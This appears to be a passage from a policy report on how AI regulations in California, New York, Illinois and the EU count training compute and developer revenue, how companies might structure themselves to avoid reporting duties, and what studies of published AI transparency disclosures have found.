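DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold of 10^25. Counting experiments, failed runs and teacher models would bring the total to the threshold only if they used about twice as much compute as the pretraining. Outsiders cannot tell whether they did. Denain and Wu, who write for the research group Epoch AI, describe the final training run as the last step in a long and expensive process that includes running experiments, generating synthetic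 data, testing ideas and training models that companies never release.

DeepSeek's figure was not false, and the company disclosed what it had left out. A developer that reported compute to a regulator in the same way could give an accurate figure that omitted most of its work. The regulator would need to know what was excluded as well as the total.

### Building on an older model

A developer can also build on an existing model. If it trained that model itself, both SB 53 and the EU guidelines count the original training run along with the later work. Norvale therefore cannot train a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, add 3 × 10^25 FLOP of fine-tuning, and report only one of the two numbers.

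This largely solves a problem that Pistillo and Villalobos found in Executive Order 14110, which did not specify whether fine-tuning counted. They suggested counting it once it exceeds 15% of the original compute. A language model's error normally varies by about 1%, so they reasoned that a 2% improvement is unlikely to be chance. According to published scaling results, an improvement of that size takes about 14.4% more compute. The cutoff would exempt ordinary fine-tuning, which often takes less than 1% of the original compute, but include what they call disguised retraining. Norvale's reinforcement learning uses 36% as much compute as its pretraining, so it would count under this rule too.

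*Model expansion* is harder to deal with. A developer adds untrained parameters to a finished model and trains the larger one, which learns faster than a model trained from scratch because parts of it already work. Pistillo and Villalobos cite compute savings of 20% to 76%. Suppose Norvale uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train a small model and 4 × 10^25 to expand it. The total of 7 × 10^25 is well below the American threshold, even if the result is as capable as a model that took 1.4 × 10^26 from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10^25, or to 2 × 10^25 to be cautious.

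The two laws differ when one company modifies another's model. In California, the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer" can conflict. Suppose that one company trains a model with 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP and publishes the weights, and Norvale fine-tunes it with another 10^25. The modified model's total is 1.05 × 10^26, so it seems to be a frontier model. But a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power, and Norvale used less than a tenth of the total. If only Norvale's own computing counts, the frontier model has no frontier developer, and nobody has to report on it. If the original training also counts, Norvale takes on the duties for a model that another company mostly trained.

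The European Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as its provider only if the modification changes the model significantly. As a rule of thumb, this means the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The table applies this rule to a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, so the threshold is 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Who does the extra training | Extra compute | Total | Result |
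|---|---|---|---|
| The original provider | 2.9 × 10^24 | 1.19 × 10^25 | Must notify the Commission |
| Another company | 2.9 × 10^24 | 1.19 × 10^25 | Not a provider, so no notification |
| Another company | 3.1 × 10^24 | 1.21 × 10^25 | Becomes a provider and must notify |

Under this rule, a model could reach almost 1.33 × 10^25 FLOP without anyone having to notify the Commission. But the one-third figure is only indicative, and the Commission can look at individual cases. A provider also cannot exclude computing work from its count by hiring a contractor, because work done on its behalf counts as its own.

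If the modifying company doesn't know and can't estimate the original compute, the Commission replaces the cutoff with a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other model. For the model in the table, the second figure is 0.4% of the original compute. An upstream developer that keeps its compute secret can therefore make its customers responsible for far smaller changes.

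### When two versions are one model

AI companies often sell several versions of a model and update each of them. Whether a company reaches a threshold that applies to each model therefore depends on which versions and updates count as the same model.

In the EU, a model begins with its large pretraining run, and any later work the provider does on it counts as part of the same model. Renaming an update does not restart the count. If Norvale pretrains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and then releases two successive updates that each add 1.5 × 10^24, the total is 9.5 × 10^24 after the first and 1.1 × 10^25 after the second, which crosses the 10^25 threshold. The European Commission therefore expects providers below the threshold to keep monitoring their compute.

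Now suppose that both updates start from the original model, one for conversation and one for programming. Neither version has taken more than 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The Commission's broad definition of a model suggests counting the two versions together, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but its general rule on compute suggests counting them separately, because training the programming version did not contribute to the conversational one. The guidelines do not specify which applies.

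Distillation causes a similar conflict. If Norvale distills a small model from its own larger one, the small model could count as a later development of the same model, and its total would then include all the compute counted for the larger model. But the annex excludes the compute used to train the larger model. A provider with a distilled model near the threshold will presumably rely on the annex.

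California's SB 53 requires a separate transparency report for a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model. Large developers explain in their own frameworks how they decide when a change is substantial, so two companies could make the same change to similar models and only one would have to publish a report.

Combining separate models in one product creates another gap. If Norvale trained two general models with 6 × 10^25 FLOP each and sent each customer's question to whichever was better at it, the models behind the product would have taken 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, but neither alone would exceed the threshold. The Commission adds up the training compute when a provider merges the weights of several models into one, but Norvale would not have merged the weights of its two models.

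### Computation when customers use the model

A developer can also improve a model's answers by letting it run longer on each question, for example by having it write many answers and choosing the best. This doesn't count as training compute under SB 53 or the EU guidelines, though the EU guidelines do count it when it produces private training data.

According to Pistillo and Villalobos, using 100 to 1,000 times the normal compute per request can improve a model's performance as much as training it with about 100 times the compute. In mathematics and programming, using 100,000 to a million times the normal compute per request can match the effect of 1,000 to 10,000 times the training compute. They propose adding the equivalent training compute to the model's total. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might normally use about 10^11 FLOP per request. If its developer raised this to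 10^14 FLOP, regulators would, under their proposal, treat it as a model trained with 10^26 FLOP.

This proposal would be difficult to apply. The exchange rate varies by task, and the developer can change the setting for each request, so the same model could be above the threshold for one request and below it for the next. Pistillo and Villalobos also point out that regulators would have to watch hundreds of smaller models. Cost limits the loophole to some extent, because the developer pays for training once but pays for the extra computation every time someone asks a question.

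### Narrow and broad counts

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler argued for counting only pretraining compute. Researchers had established how compute relates to performance in pretraining, but Heim and Koessler saw no empirical basis for a threshold on pretraining and fine-tuning compute combined. Fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and at most about 14%, apart from one small robotics model. Measuring fine-tuning compute would also be a burden, because many companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly.

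They knew that work after pretraining could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, but they wanted regulators to detect such gains by testing the models, with compute as an initial filter. They also thought the exact method of measuring compute was not critical, because pretraining compute was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the difference between Norvale's lowest and highest totals, 7 and 14.5, is roughly six months of growth, so a narrow count would delay coverage by about one model generation at most.

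The argument about size weakens as developers spend more on reinforcement learning. In Norvale's case, leaving out reinforcement learning removes more than a quarter of the 9.5 × 10^25 total. The argument about growth depends on developers moving past the threshold, but Anthropic wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with under 10^26 operations. If models stay near the threshold for years, the counting rule can determine whether they are covered throughout that period.

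Heim and Koessler also considered compute hard to game, because a developer that uses less of it generally gets a weaker model. That is true if the developer simply trains less. But under a rule that counts only pretraining, Norvale could move work from pretraining to reinforcement learning, lower its official figure and perhaps end up with a better model.

Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* warns that a simple sum of pretraining compute and later compute may become a steadily worse guide to capability, because an operation after pretraining can improve a model far more than one during it. Pistillo and Villalobos propose adjustments meant to correct for such differences, but regulators would need to revise them whenever training methods changed.

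Researchers who want a broader count have proposed seven principles for an accounting standard. They object that counting only end-to-end training and excluding discarded branches would let developers keep large parts of their work out of oversight.

| Principle | What it would mean for Norvale |
|---|---|
| Count work throughout development | The teacher and the failed runs count, for a total of 14.5 × 10^25 |
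| Leave out the compute and cost behind existing open resources | Training a teacher that Norvale had downloaded for free would not count |
| Leave out work to reduce risks | Extra safety work could not push Norvale over the threshold |
| Allow reasonable estimates | Norvale could estimate the compute for experiments with incomplete logs |
| Require itemized reports | Norvale would list each kind of work separately |
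| Set independent thresholds for compute and cost | A cheap training run could still exceed the compute threshold |
| Update the thresholds and standards regularly | Regulators could respond when developers move work into a new category |

Letting either threshold apply on its own would have mattered under SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, which mainly covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and also cost more than $100 million to train. Heim and Koessler's optimistic estimate is that renting the chips for a run of that size would cost about $70 million, so a developer that found a good price could have avoided coverage without reducing its compute.

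Exempting safety work lets developers argue about what qualifies, because reinforcement learning that teaches a model to follow instructions can make it both safer and more useful. If Norvale could label a fifth of its reinforcement learning as safety work, its total would fall by 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission's narrower exemption covers evaluations and *red-teaming*, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, as long as they only diagnose problems and do not improve the model's capabilities.

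A broad count is also harder to predict, because Norvale can plan its pretraining but cannot know how many runs will fail. In its yearly review, California's Department of Technology must consider whether developers can tell before training starts that the law will cover them, and how complicated the test is. Both considerations favor a narrower count, while the goal of capturing the most capable models favors a broader one.

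Itemized reports would help under either approach. If Norvale reported 7 × 10^25 operations for pretraining, 2.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, 2 × 10^25 for the teacher, 1 × 10^25 for synthetic data and 2 × 10^25 for discarded runs, regulators could calculate the total under any counting rule and see how much the rule changed it. The EU already requires a provider that notifies the Commission to describe how it estimated its compute. But in the American states, a developer that reaches 9.5 × 10^25 by its own count files nothing. Itemizing would reveal the other 5 × 10^25 only if developers had to submit the breakdown starting well below the threshold.

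## How revenue tests and company structure decide who is covered

A developer that has passed 10^26 FLOP, however the compute is counted, can still avoid most of the American reporting duties if its revenue is too low. The three state laws apply a $500 million test to the combined revenue of a developer and its affiliates in the previous calendar year, so coverage depends on which companies a regulator includes and which year's revenue counts. The EU's duties for models with systemic risk have no revenue test.

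### What the definitions cover

California's statute counts all of a company's revenue, including sales outside AI and outside the state. A supermarket chain with $2 billion in sales would therefore become a large frontier developer as soon as it began training its first frontier model. A laboratory that had raised $5 billion but sold nothing would not, because investment is not revenue.

Using the preceding year's revenue creates a delay. Suppose Norvale earned $300 million in 2026 and $4 billion in 2027. It would not become a large frontier developer until January 2028, even if it sold a frontier model throughout 2027.

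A company near the revenue threshold may also have some choice in how it records revenue. If customers paid $600 million for Norvale's model through a cloud company that kept a fifth, Norvale might record the full $600 million or only the $480 million it received. SB 53 does not define gross revenue or specify whether payments between affiliates count.

All three laws define an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the developer, directly or through intermediaries, but none of them defines control. A majority owner clearly has control. An investor with 30% of the votes and several board seats might also have it in practice if the remaining votes are spread among many shareholders. The law firm Steptoe says that a developer's affiliates "potentially" include major investors. An investor with a minority of the votes is not an affiliate if control requires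 a majority, however much money it has put in. If practical influence is enough, some minority investors are affiliates, and so are the other companies they control. Under either reading, an investor could reduce the risk of being an affiliate by taking non-voting shares.

The laws also differ on who counts as having trained a model. California and New York cover a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, so a company remains a frontier developer after it stops training. The Illinois law uses "trains, or initiates", so a company that had stopped training might argue that the law no longer applied to it. Illinois and New York also define "person" to include a joint venture or a "group of persons acting in concert", which may let officials treat several companies as one developer. California's SB 53 has no such definition.

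### Four company structures

In each of these invented cases, somebody trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, twice the American threshold.

| Structure | Revenue in the preceding year | Is the company that trains the model a large frontier developer in California? |
|---|---|---|
| A subsidiary trains the model and its parent sells it | Parent $3 billion, subsidiary none | Yes |
| Two companies own equal halves of a joint venture, which trains the model | $400 million each, venture none | Unclear |
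| A spin-off trains the model and licenses it to its former parent | Former parent $3 billion, spin-off $450 million | Probably not, if the two are independent |
| A well-funded laboratory trains the model | $20 million | No, unless it has a high-revenue affiliate |

The parent controls the subsidiary, so the revenue test easily covers them. But the subsidiary trained the model, so on a literal reading only the subsidiary has the duties. If the parent's chief executive made a false statement about the model's catastrophic risks, the parent could argue that SB 53 prohibits only frontier developers from making such statements. The attorney general could reply that the parent directed the training and therefore trained the model too. That argument would be easier to make in New York or Illinois, where the two companies may count as a group acting in concert.

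In the joint venture, each owner can block decisions but neither can make them alone. If shared control counts as control, the venture has two affiliates with combined revenue of $800 million and is a large frontier developer. If control requires a majority, the venture has no affiliates and no revenue. Changing the split to 60–40 would make the larger owner an affiliate and probably exclude the smaller one, for a total of $400 million. The owners could then stay below California's revenue threshold, though New York and Illinois could still try to count them as a group.

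Suppose Norvale spins off its researchers into a new company and distributes the shares to its shareholders. If one founder has most of the votes in both companies, they are under common control and their revenues are combined. If the shareholders are scattered and the boards are separate, only the spin-off's revenue counts. A license could still give Norvale control if it let Norvale decide which models the spin-off trains and when it releases them.

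A new spin-off would not even have to keep its license fees below $500 million in its first year, because it had no revenue the year before. The state could argue that Norvale's revenue from that earlier year should count because the researchers were still part of Norvale, but SB 53 does not specify the date for deciding whether two companies are affiliates.

Norvale would also have to create the spin-off before training began. If it started the run and then handed it over, it would have "initiated the training" and would be a frontier developer itself. If Norvale had trained earlier frontier models but not the licensed one, it would probably still have to publish a transparency report on the licensed model. SB 53 requires a report from a frontier developer that deploys a new frontier model and does not explicitly require that the developer trained that model. The arrangement therefore works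 best for a company that has never trained a frontier model.

The laboratory does not need to restructure, because it has only the lighter duties of a frontier developer. If it keeps the model for its own staff, it may not have to publish anything, even if the model is as capable as any on the market.

The legislature wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier. This laboratory is small only in its sales.

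### How the revenue line moved

In July 2025, SB 53 defined a "large developer" by training compute alone, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The committee then added a threshold of $100 million in annual revenue to avoid overburdening smaller startups.

By September, legislators had raised the revenue threshold to $500 million and divided the duties into two levels. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed these among the changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. Under the new version, developers with revenue between $100 million and $500 million would have lighter duties instead of the full set. Developers below $100 million, which the July amendment would have exempted, would also have the lighter duties.

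The July version would also have let California's attorney general redefine "large developer" by regulation from 2027. The attorney general would have had to consider whether outsiders could verify who was covered, and would have needed new legislation to extend the definition to poorly resourced developers or those far behind the frontier. Later amendments removed this power, and the Department of Technology now only makes recommendations. If a company finds a structure that escapes the definition, the legislature has to pass another law to cover it.

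New York also moved toward a revenue test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the state's 2026 amendment replaced a compute-based definition of large developers, which narrowed the group with extra duties. The New York State Senate's text of the act lets the state's new AI office make rules to implement it. The office could probably use this power to define control, but not to change the $500 million revenue threshold.

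### Ownership disclosures

New York and Illinois will require large frontier developers to disclose who owns them. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did so in the previous five years. It must renew this disclosure every two years, or sooner if ownership of the frontier model changes or other information changes materially. Illinois has similar rules for private companies but requires renewal every year.

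The five-year history could reveal a parent that had recently sold its stake in a developer, and the renewal rule could reveal the transfer of a finished model to another company. But a developer does not have to disclose its affiliates or their revenues, so an official who sees an investor's name must still find out what else that investor controls. For a listed company, New York requires only the names of owners with at least 50%, so an investor with 40% need not be named, even though that investor might well control the company.

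If the joint venture's lawyers conclude that it has no affiliates, it will not file a statement, so New York will not receive the ownership information that might lead an official to disagree. The specific penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered, although the state can also seek other penalties.

### Disregarding arrangements made to avoid a duty

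US merger law responds more directly to artificial structures. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to notify the government before certain large mergers and acquisitions. Under rule 801.90 in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Transactions or devices for avoidance* (2010), officials disregard any transaction or device meant to avoid this duty and apply the law to the substance of what the companies did.

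LegalFix's *Transactions or devices for avoidance*, a copy of the rule, gives the example of two companies that plan a joint venture worth more than $100 million. Instead of notifying the government, one company creates a new subsidiary and takes half of its authorized shares. The partner can then join in steps that each look too small to report, but the rule lets officials treat the steps together as a single joint venture.

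The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) judges purpose by considering whether the companies had reasons other than avoidance, as Epstein Becker Green's *The FTC Explains How It Determines Whether a Transaction Is Structured* discusses. The agency has also become less willing to exempt whole categories of arrangement. Its staff used to advise that a special dividend, a one-time payment to shareholders, could never be an avoidance device, but later withdrew that advice.

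California's and New York's AI laws have no equivalent clause. With one, an official could treat Norvale and its spin-off as one developer if Norvale had created the spin-off only to escape reporting. The official would have to prove that purpose, and Norvale would probably say that a separate company could raise money or recruit researchers more easily. Norvale's internal emails might be the only evidence against that explanation. Even with such a clause, a developer could still train a smaller model to avoid reporting, because a run of 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP is actually below the threshold.

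There appears to be no documented case of an AI company restructuring to avoid an AI reporting duty. The closest is a dispute over merger notification. Nvidia took a nonexclusive license to the technology of Groq, another chip company, and agreed to hire its key employees instead of buying the company. HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) reports that Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Nvidia's chief executive in March 2026, suggesting that the deal may have been structured to avoid notification. The companies apparently did not notify the government because of the deal's structure. The senators' letter is an allegation, but the deal shows that an AI company can get much of what it wants from another without buying it. A developer could use the same kind of deal to obtain a model without acquiring an affiliate.

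The lack of cases is weak evidence that companies are not avoiding the AI laws. California's duties began only in January 2026, and a company that stays outside them files nothing to examine. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports that some observers worry companies will arrange their operations to stay under $500 million in revenue. It estimates that the law covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Companies of that size could hardly get below $500 million by moving a few contracts. The temptation is greater for a newer laboratory with revenue of $450 million, or for one with a rich investor whose status as an affiliate is doubtful.

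### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan argued that a company's own characteristics should usually decide whether it is covered. Their sample trigger would cover a company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or that plans to spend that much in the current one. They offered the figure only as an illustration.

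This trigger would work better for the four structures than a revenue test, as long as the company that trains the model does the spending. If the laboratory spends $2 billion on research, it would be covered despite its $20 million in sales. The joint venture and the spin-off would be covered if they spend more than $1 billion themselves, whoever controls them. Including planned spending would also remove most of the delay.

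One argument for this approach is that training compute has become a worse guide to what a model can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and programming and almost certainly took less than 10^26 operations to train. They also expect that disputes over how to count compute will produce different answers in different states and encourage developers to keep their models just below the threshold. Companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models, so legislators would have to update a spending trigger less often.

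Their other main argument is that some risks do not come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Rules that apply to the whole company can cover both risks. They can also require reports at regular intervals, which avoids having to decide when an update counts as a new model.

SB 53's compute threshold depends on a model, but some of its duties apply to the whole company. A large frontier developer's framework must cover matters such as cybersecurity and internal governance. Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested that combining a model-based trigger with company-wide duties could be a sensible intermediate step. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would set duties according to the developer's size, as Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier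 AI Governance* describes.

A company could try to stay under a $1 billion threshold for research spending by dividing that spending among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to combine related companies. For example, labor law can treat several businesses as one integrated enterprise, and banking regulators test for common control. They also expect attempts at evasion to be easy to notice because so few companies are at the frontier. Their reply is convincing for a well-known company that suddenly splits in three, but less so for a new group of laboratories with overlapping investors, because officials would again have to decide what counts as control.

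Spending can be hard to count too. Suppose Norvale buys $2 billion of chips and uses them 45% of the time for research and the rest to serve customers. It could count $900 million as research spending in the year of purchase, or $180 million a year for five years. A regulator could at least check the figure against the company's financial accounts, but it would need its own rules for allocating shared costs.

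A high spending threshold would also miss some models that a compute threshold catches. Heim and Koessler estimated that a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, so an efficient developer could train a frontier model and spend far less than $1 billion in the year. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that smaller, specialized models might become as dangerous as the large ones the bill targeted. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that regulating only the biggest developers may not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread widely. They think frontier companies would still need their own rules, but admit that they have no very good answer for less advanced systems.

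## What comparisons of published AI disclosures find

Several groups of researchers have compared what developers publish by listing the facts a developer should disclose, searching each company's documents for them, and counting what they find. Companies published most of these documents voluntarily, so the results mainly show how companies report when no law requires specific disclosures.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

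Researchers at Stanford and other universities have run the Foundation Model Transparency Index since 2023. "Foundation model" means roughly what EU law calls a general-purpose model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, which has 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources that went into a model, such as data and compute, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company responds to misuse. A company's score is the number of indicators it satisfies.

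The team contacted 23 companies. Seven submitted their own reports, and the team compiled reports from public documents for six more, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. Two researchers independently scored each company on every indicator and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores. They settled the rest by discussion. The companies then had a chance to respond, and their responses raised the average score by almost 10 points.

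The final average was 40.69. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Google scored 41 and OpenAI 35.

| Information | Companies that disclosed it, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Log of changes to the model | 13 |
| Results of capability tests, at release | 12 |
| Who provided the computing | 9 |
| Thresholds for unacceptable risk | 7 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Compute for the final training run | 2 |
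| Compute including research and experiments | 2 |
| Cost of building the model | 2 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

The last item matters because a model that has seen the test questions in training may score well from memory.

The two companies that disclosed their training compute were IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses. Probably neither was close to the American threshold. IBM put the cost of one model's final pretraining run at $2 million, out of $10 million for the whole project, and Writer spent about $6 million on compute. Even at Heim and Koessler's optimistic price of $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, $6 million would pay for less than 10^25 FLOP. Wan and colleagues found that developers were least open about the models that, by outside estimates, took the most compute.

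The average score in 2024 was 58. The drop since then may reflect changes to the index as well as greater secrecy among companies. The team replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, made others stricter, and added four companies that averaged only 21.5. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report also fell from 74% to 30%, according to the project's results page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

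Nine companies appear in both editions. Seven of them scored lower in 2025, but IBM and Writer improved so much that the nine lost only five or six points on average. Most of the 17-point drop therefore comes from comparing different sets of companies. Still, Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14.

### Safety commitments

Starting in 2023, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing models and protecting their weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two authors independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores. Vague wording in the commitments was a main source of disagreement. Companies' overall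 scores ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI, with an average of 53%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only 17% can be right, because the other five companies each met at most two of the three indicators, so the average cannot exceed 20.8%.

The scores in this study don't prove whether a company kept its promises. A company could get a zero without breaking a promise, because the companies had mostly not promised to publish evidence. Several companies got full marks for labeling AI-generated images and audio because they made no models that produce them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

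Frontier safety frameworks contain more detailed promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Schaffelder, Campos and Papadatos, 2025) scored 12 of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices in the group would have scored 54%. Many commitments were too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them. By July 2026 several large developers had published fuller frameworks, but some still lacked numerical thresholds or truly independent audits, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

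Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared 12 pairs of successive framework versions from seven companies and checked whether each company's changelog or announcement described what had changed. xAI published no account of its four revisions. In the other eight pairs, the companies' accounts failed to identify 252 of 392 material changes, or 64%. The figure drops to 30% if mentioning the general type of change counts as identifying it.

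Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. On the stricter count, companies failed to identify 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of those that strengthened a commitment. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide them, since the people who write a changelog may be more enthusiastic about what they have added.

The coding is the weakest part of this study. One of Anthropic's Claude models did the first pass, including for Anthropic's own frameworks, and Zhu reviewed the disputed cases. No second person coded the documents. Two other Claude models then coded a sample of 50 commitments. On whether a change was material, their agreement with the final codes was 0.94 and 1.00, where 1 is perfect. On whether the company had announced the change, it was about 0.6, below the usual minimum of 0.667. Most of the disagreements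 were about whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly, so the 30% figure is more reliable than the 64%.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of materially modifying a framework. On the stricter count, the share of unidentified changes was 60% in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% in the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law's effect. However, a company can explain why it revised its framework without listing everything it changed.

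### System cards

Developers often publish a *system card* with a new model, describing how they tested it and what safeguards it has. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined whether readers can connect the results in these and similar documents to the model customers use. They scored nine providers on up to 29 questions. Scores averaged 16.4 out of 37 points and ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. One person did the scoring and a co-author checked the evidence without scoring it again, so there is no measure of agreement between scorers.

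Seven of the nine providers published numerical safety results. Only Anthropic even partly identified the exact version it had tested. No provider gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they were using was the one described in the document. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but software developers can select dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The card does not specify which dated version produced the results.

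A provider could solve part of this problem with existing technology. Replicate, a company that hosts models, labels each version with a code calculated from its contents, so a changed version gets a different code. Without a similar label, an outsider may not notice that a developer has modified a model enough to require a new transparency report under SB 53.

Outsiders could also repeat the tests, but six of the nine providers have terms of service that restrict or might restrict this. Cohere explicitly prohibits benchmarking. The other five prohibit certain competitive uses, and it is unclear whether those clauses cover independent safety testing.

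Smaller developers' documents have similar gaps. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 model cards, which are usually shorter than system cards. More than 90% of the cards included technical categories, but safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half.

### Missing baselines, changed settings and dropped categories

An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, defined as "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The next version compared progress with "historical rates" and left out the doubling. This made the threshold vaguer, because nobody can calculate whether a model has crossed it without a number or a period for comparison. Zhu points out that the company nevertheless announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels, which is a favourable description of this change even if it was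 true of other levels.

Test results can also lack the details needed to compare them. *EvalCards* (2025) could not establish which metric or prompting method Google had used for Gemini Flash 2.0's benchmark scores. Readers who do not know the test settings cannot rule out that a new model outscored its predecessor only because it was given more attempts at each question. Google's release post also mentioned an internal safety review but gave no concrete findings.

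Anthropic states in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it ran its tests on the final version. But according to Abraham and Bucknall, some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest results from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. This choice is cautious because it is more likely to overstate the danger than understate it, but it means those figures may not describe the model on sale.

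Wan and colleagues found that companies had stopped publishing some information in 2025 that they had disclosed in 2024. OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider, then stopped naming one. Meta had listed the kinds of harmful behavior it restricted in Llama 2 but published no similar list for Llama 4. AI21 Labs had disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions, but a year later it wrote instead that its compute providers had active sustainability programs.

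Meta's emissions figures for Llama 4 are an example of favourable framing. The company estimated that training the model caused 1,999 tons of greenhouse gas emissions, based on where it used the electricity, and zero after counting its clean-energy purchases. The model card included both figures, but the zero alone would mislead readers about how much energy the training used.

Inconsistencies can be harder to find because companies replace documents. Zhu found nine files that companies had changed without changing the version label, and the changes to two of them were material. Two people could therefore quote different promises from what appears to be the same version of a framework.

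### False reports and the effect of scoring

None of these methods would catch a consistent lie. Suppose Norvale reports that it trained a model with 500 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens, using 9 × 10^25 FLOP. The three numbers fit the standard formula, and Norvale gets the point for disclosing its compute. If it actually used 40 trillion tokens, the true total was 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is over the American threshold. Comparing its documents would not reveal this. A competitor that published nothing would score lower than Norvale, even though it had said nothing false.

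*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, partly because their published frameworks create a written record that regulators can use if a claim turns out to be wrong. That record deters misleading claims only if someone can get evidence from outside it, such as training logs or an employee's account.

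A scored list also rewards companies for publishing whatever is on it. In the Transparency Index, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, while those whose reports the researchers compiled averaged 25. Part of this gap probably reflects real differences in openness. On six indicators that depend on something inherently public, such as released weights, companies that wrote their own reports satisfied an average of 4.6, and the others 3.5. That difference is much smaller than the gap in total scores, so the effort of filling in the form seems to matter a great deal. Almost all of IBM's answers followed the format of the examples the researchers supplied.

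A useful change can count as a loss of information on the list. In 2024 Meta disclosed that it had trained its model on 16,000 chips. In 2025 it instead gave a total of 7.38 million chip-hours without the number of chips, which Wan and colleagues classed as a partial loss of information. Chip-hours are more useful for estimating training compute because they combine the number of chips with how long they ran.

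Companies that want a better score sometimes publish information they would otherwise have kept private. Eight of the 13 companies in the Index now disclose how they protect their model weights, and some did so for the first time because the researchers asked.

### Why companies withhold information

Anthropic gave the same explanation for 27 of the 100 indicators, saying that the information was proprietary and that withholding it protected its competitive advantage and intellectual property. Google gave more specific explanations. It argued that publishing its compute, together with parameter counts and other details, could help competitors work out its methods and attackers reverse-engineer its models.

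The formula for training compute partly supports Google's argument. AI21 disclosed in 2024 that it had trained a model on 1.2 trillion tokens using 6 × 10^23 FLOP. If the model trained once on all of that text, anyone could calculate that it had about 83 billion parameters. But a compute total alone reveals much less. A total of 2.25 × 10^25 FLOP could mean 250 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, or half as many parameters and twice as many tokens. The argument also applies mainly to publication. A company could give a regulator the figure in confidence, or tell the public only whether it exceeded 10^26 FLOP.

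Security is a better reason for withholding details of how a company protects its weights than for not describing its protections at all. At least one company satisfied each of Wang and colleagues' indicators on weight security, so the others could probably disclose more without much risk. Google also argued that describing its training data could help people who want to corrupt it. This could justify leaving out exact sources, but it is a weaker reason for not disclosing the total amount of data.

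Some companies may find reporting too much work. One declined to take part in the Index because its team was too busy. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* predicts that each additional report will take relatively little staff time and money once a developer has a system for producing them, though it did not study either. The Index somewhat supports this view, since Writer and AI21 had the second- and third-highest scores despite being far smaller than Google.

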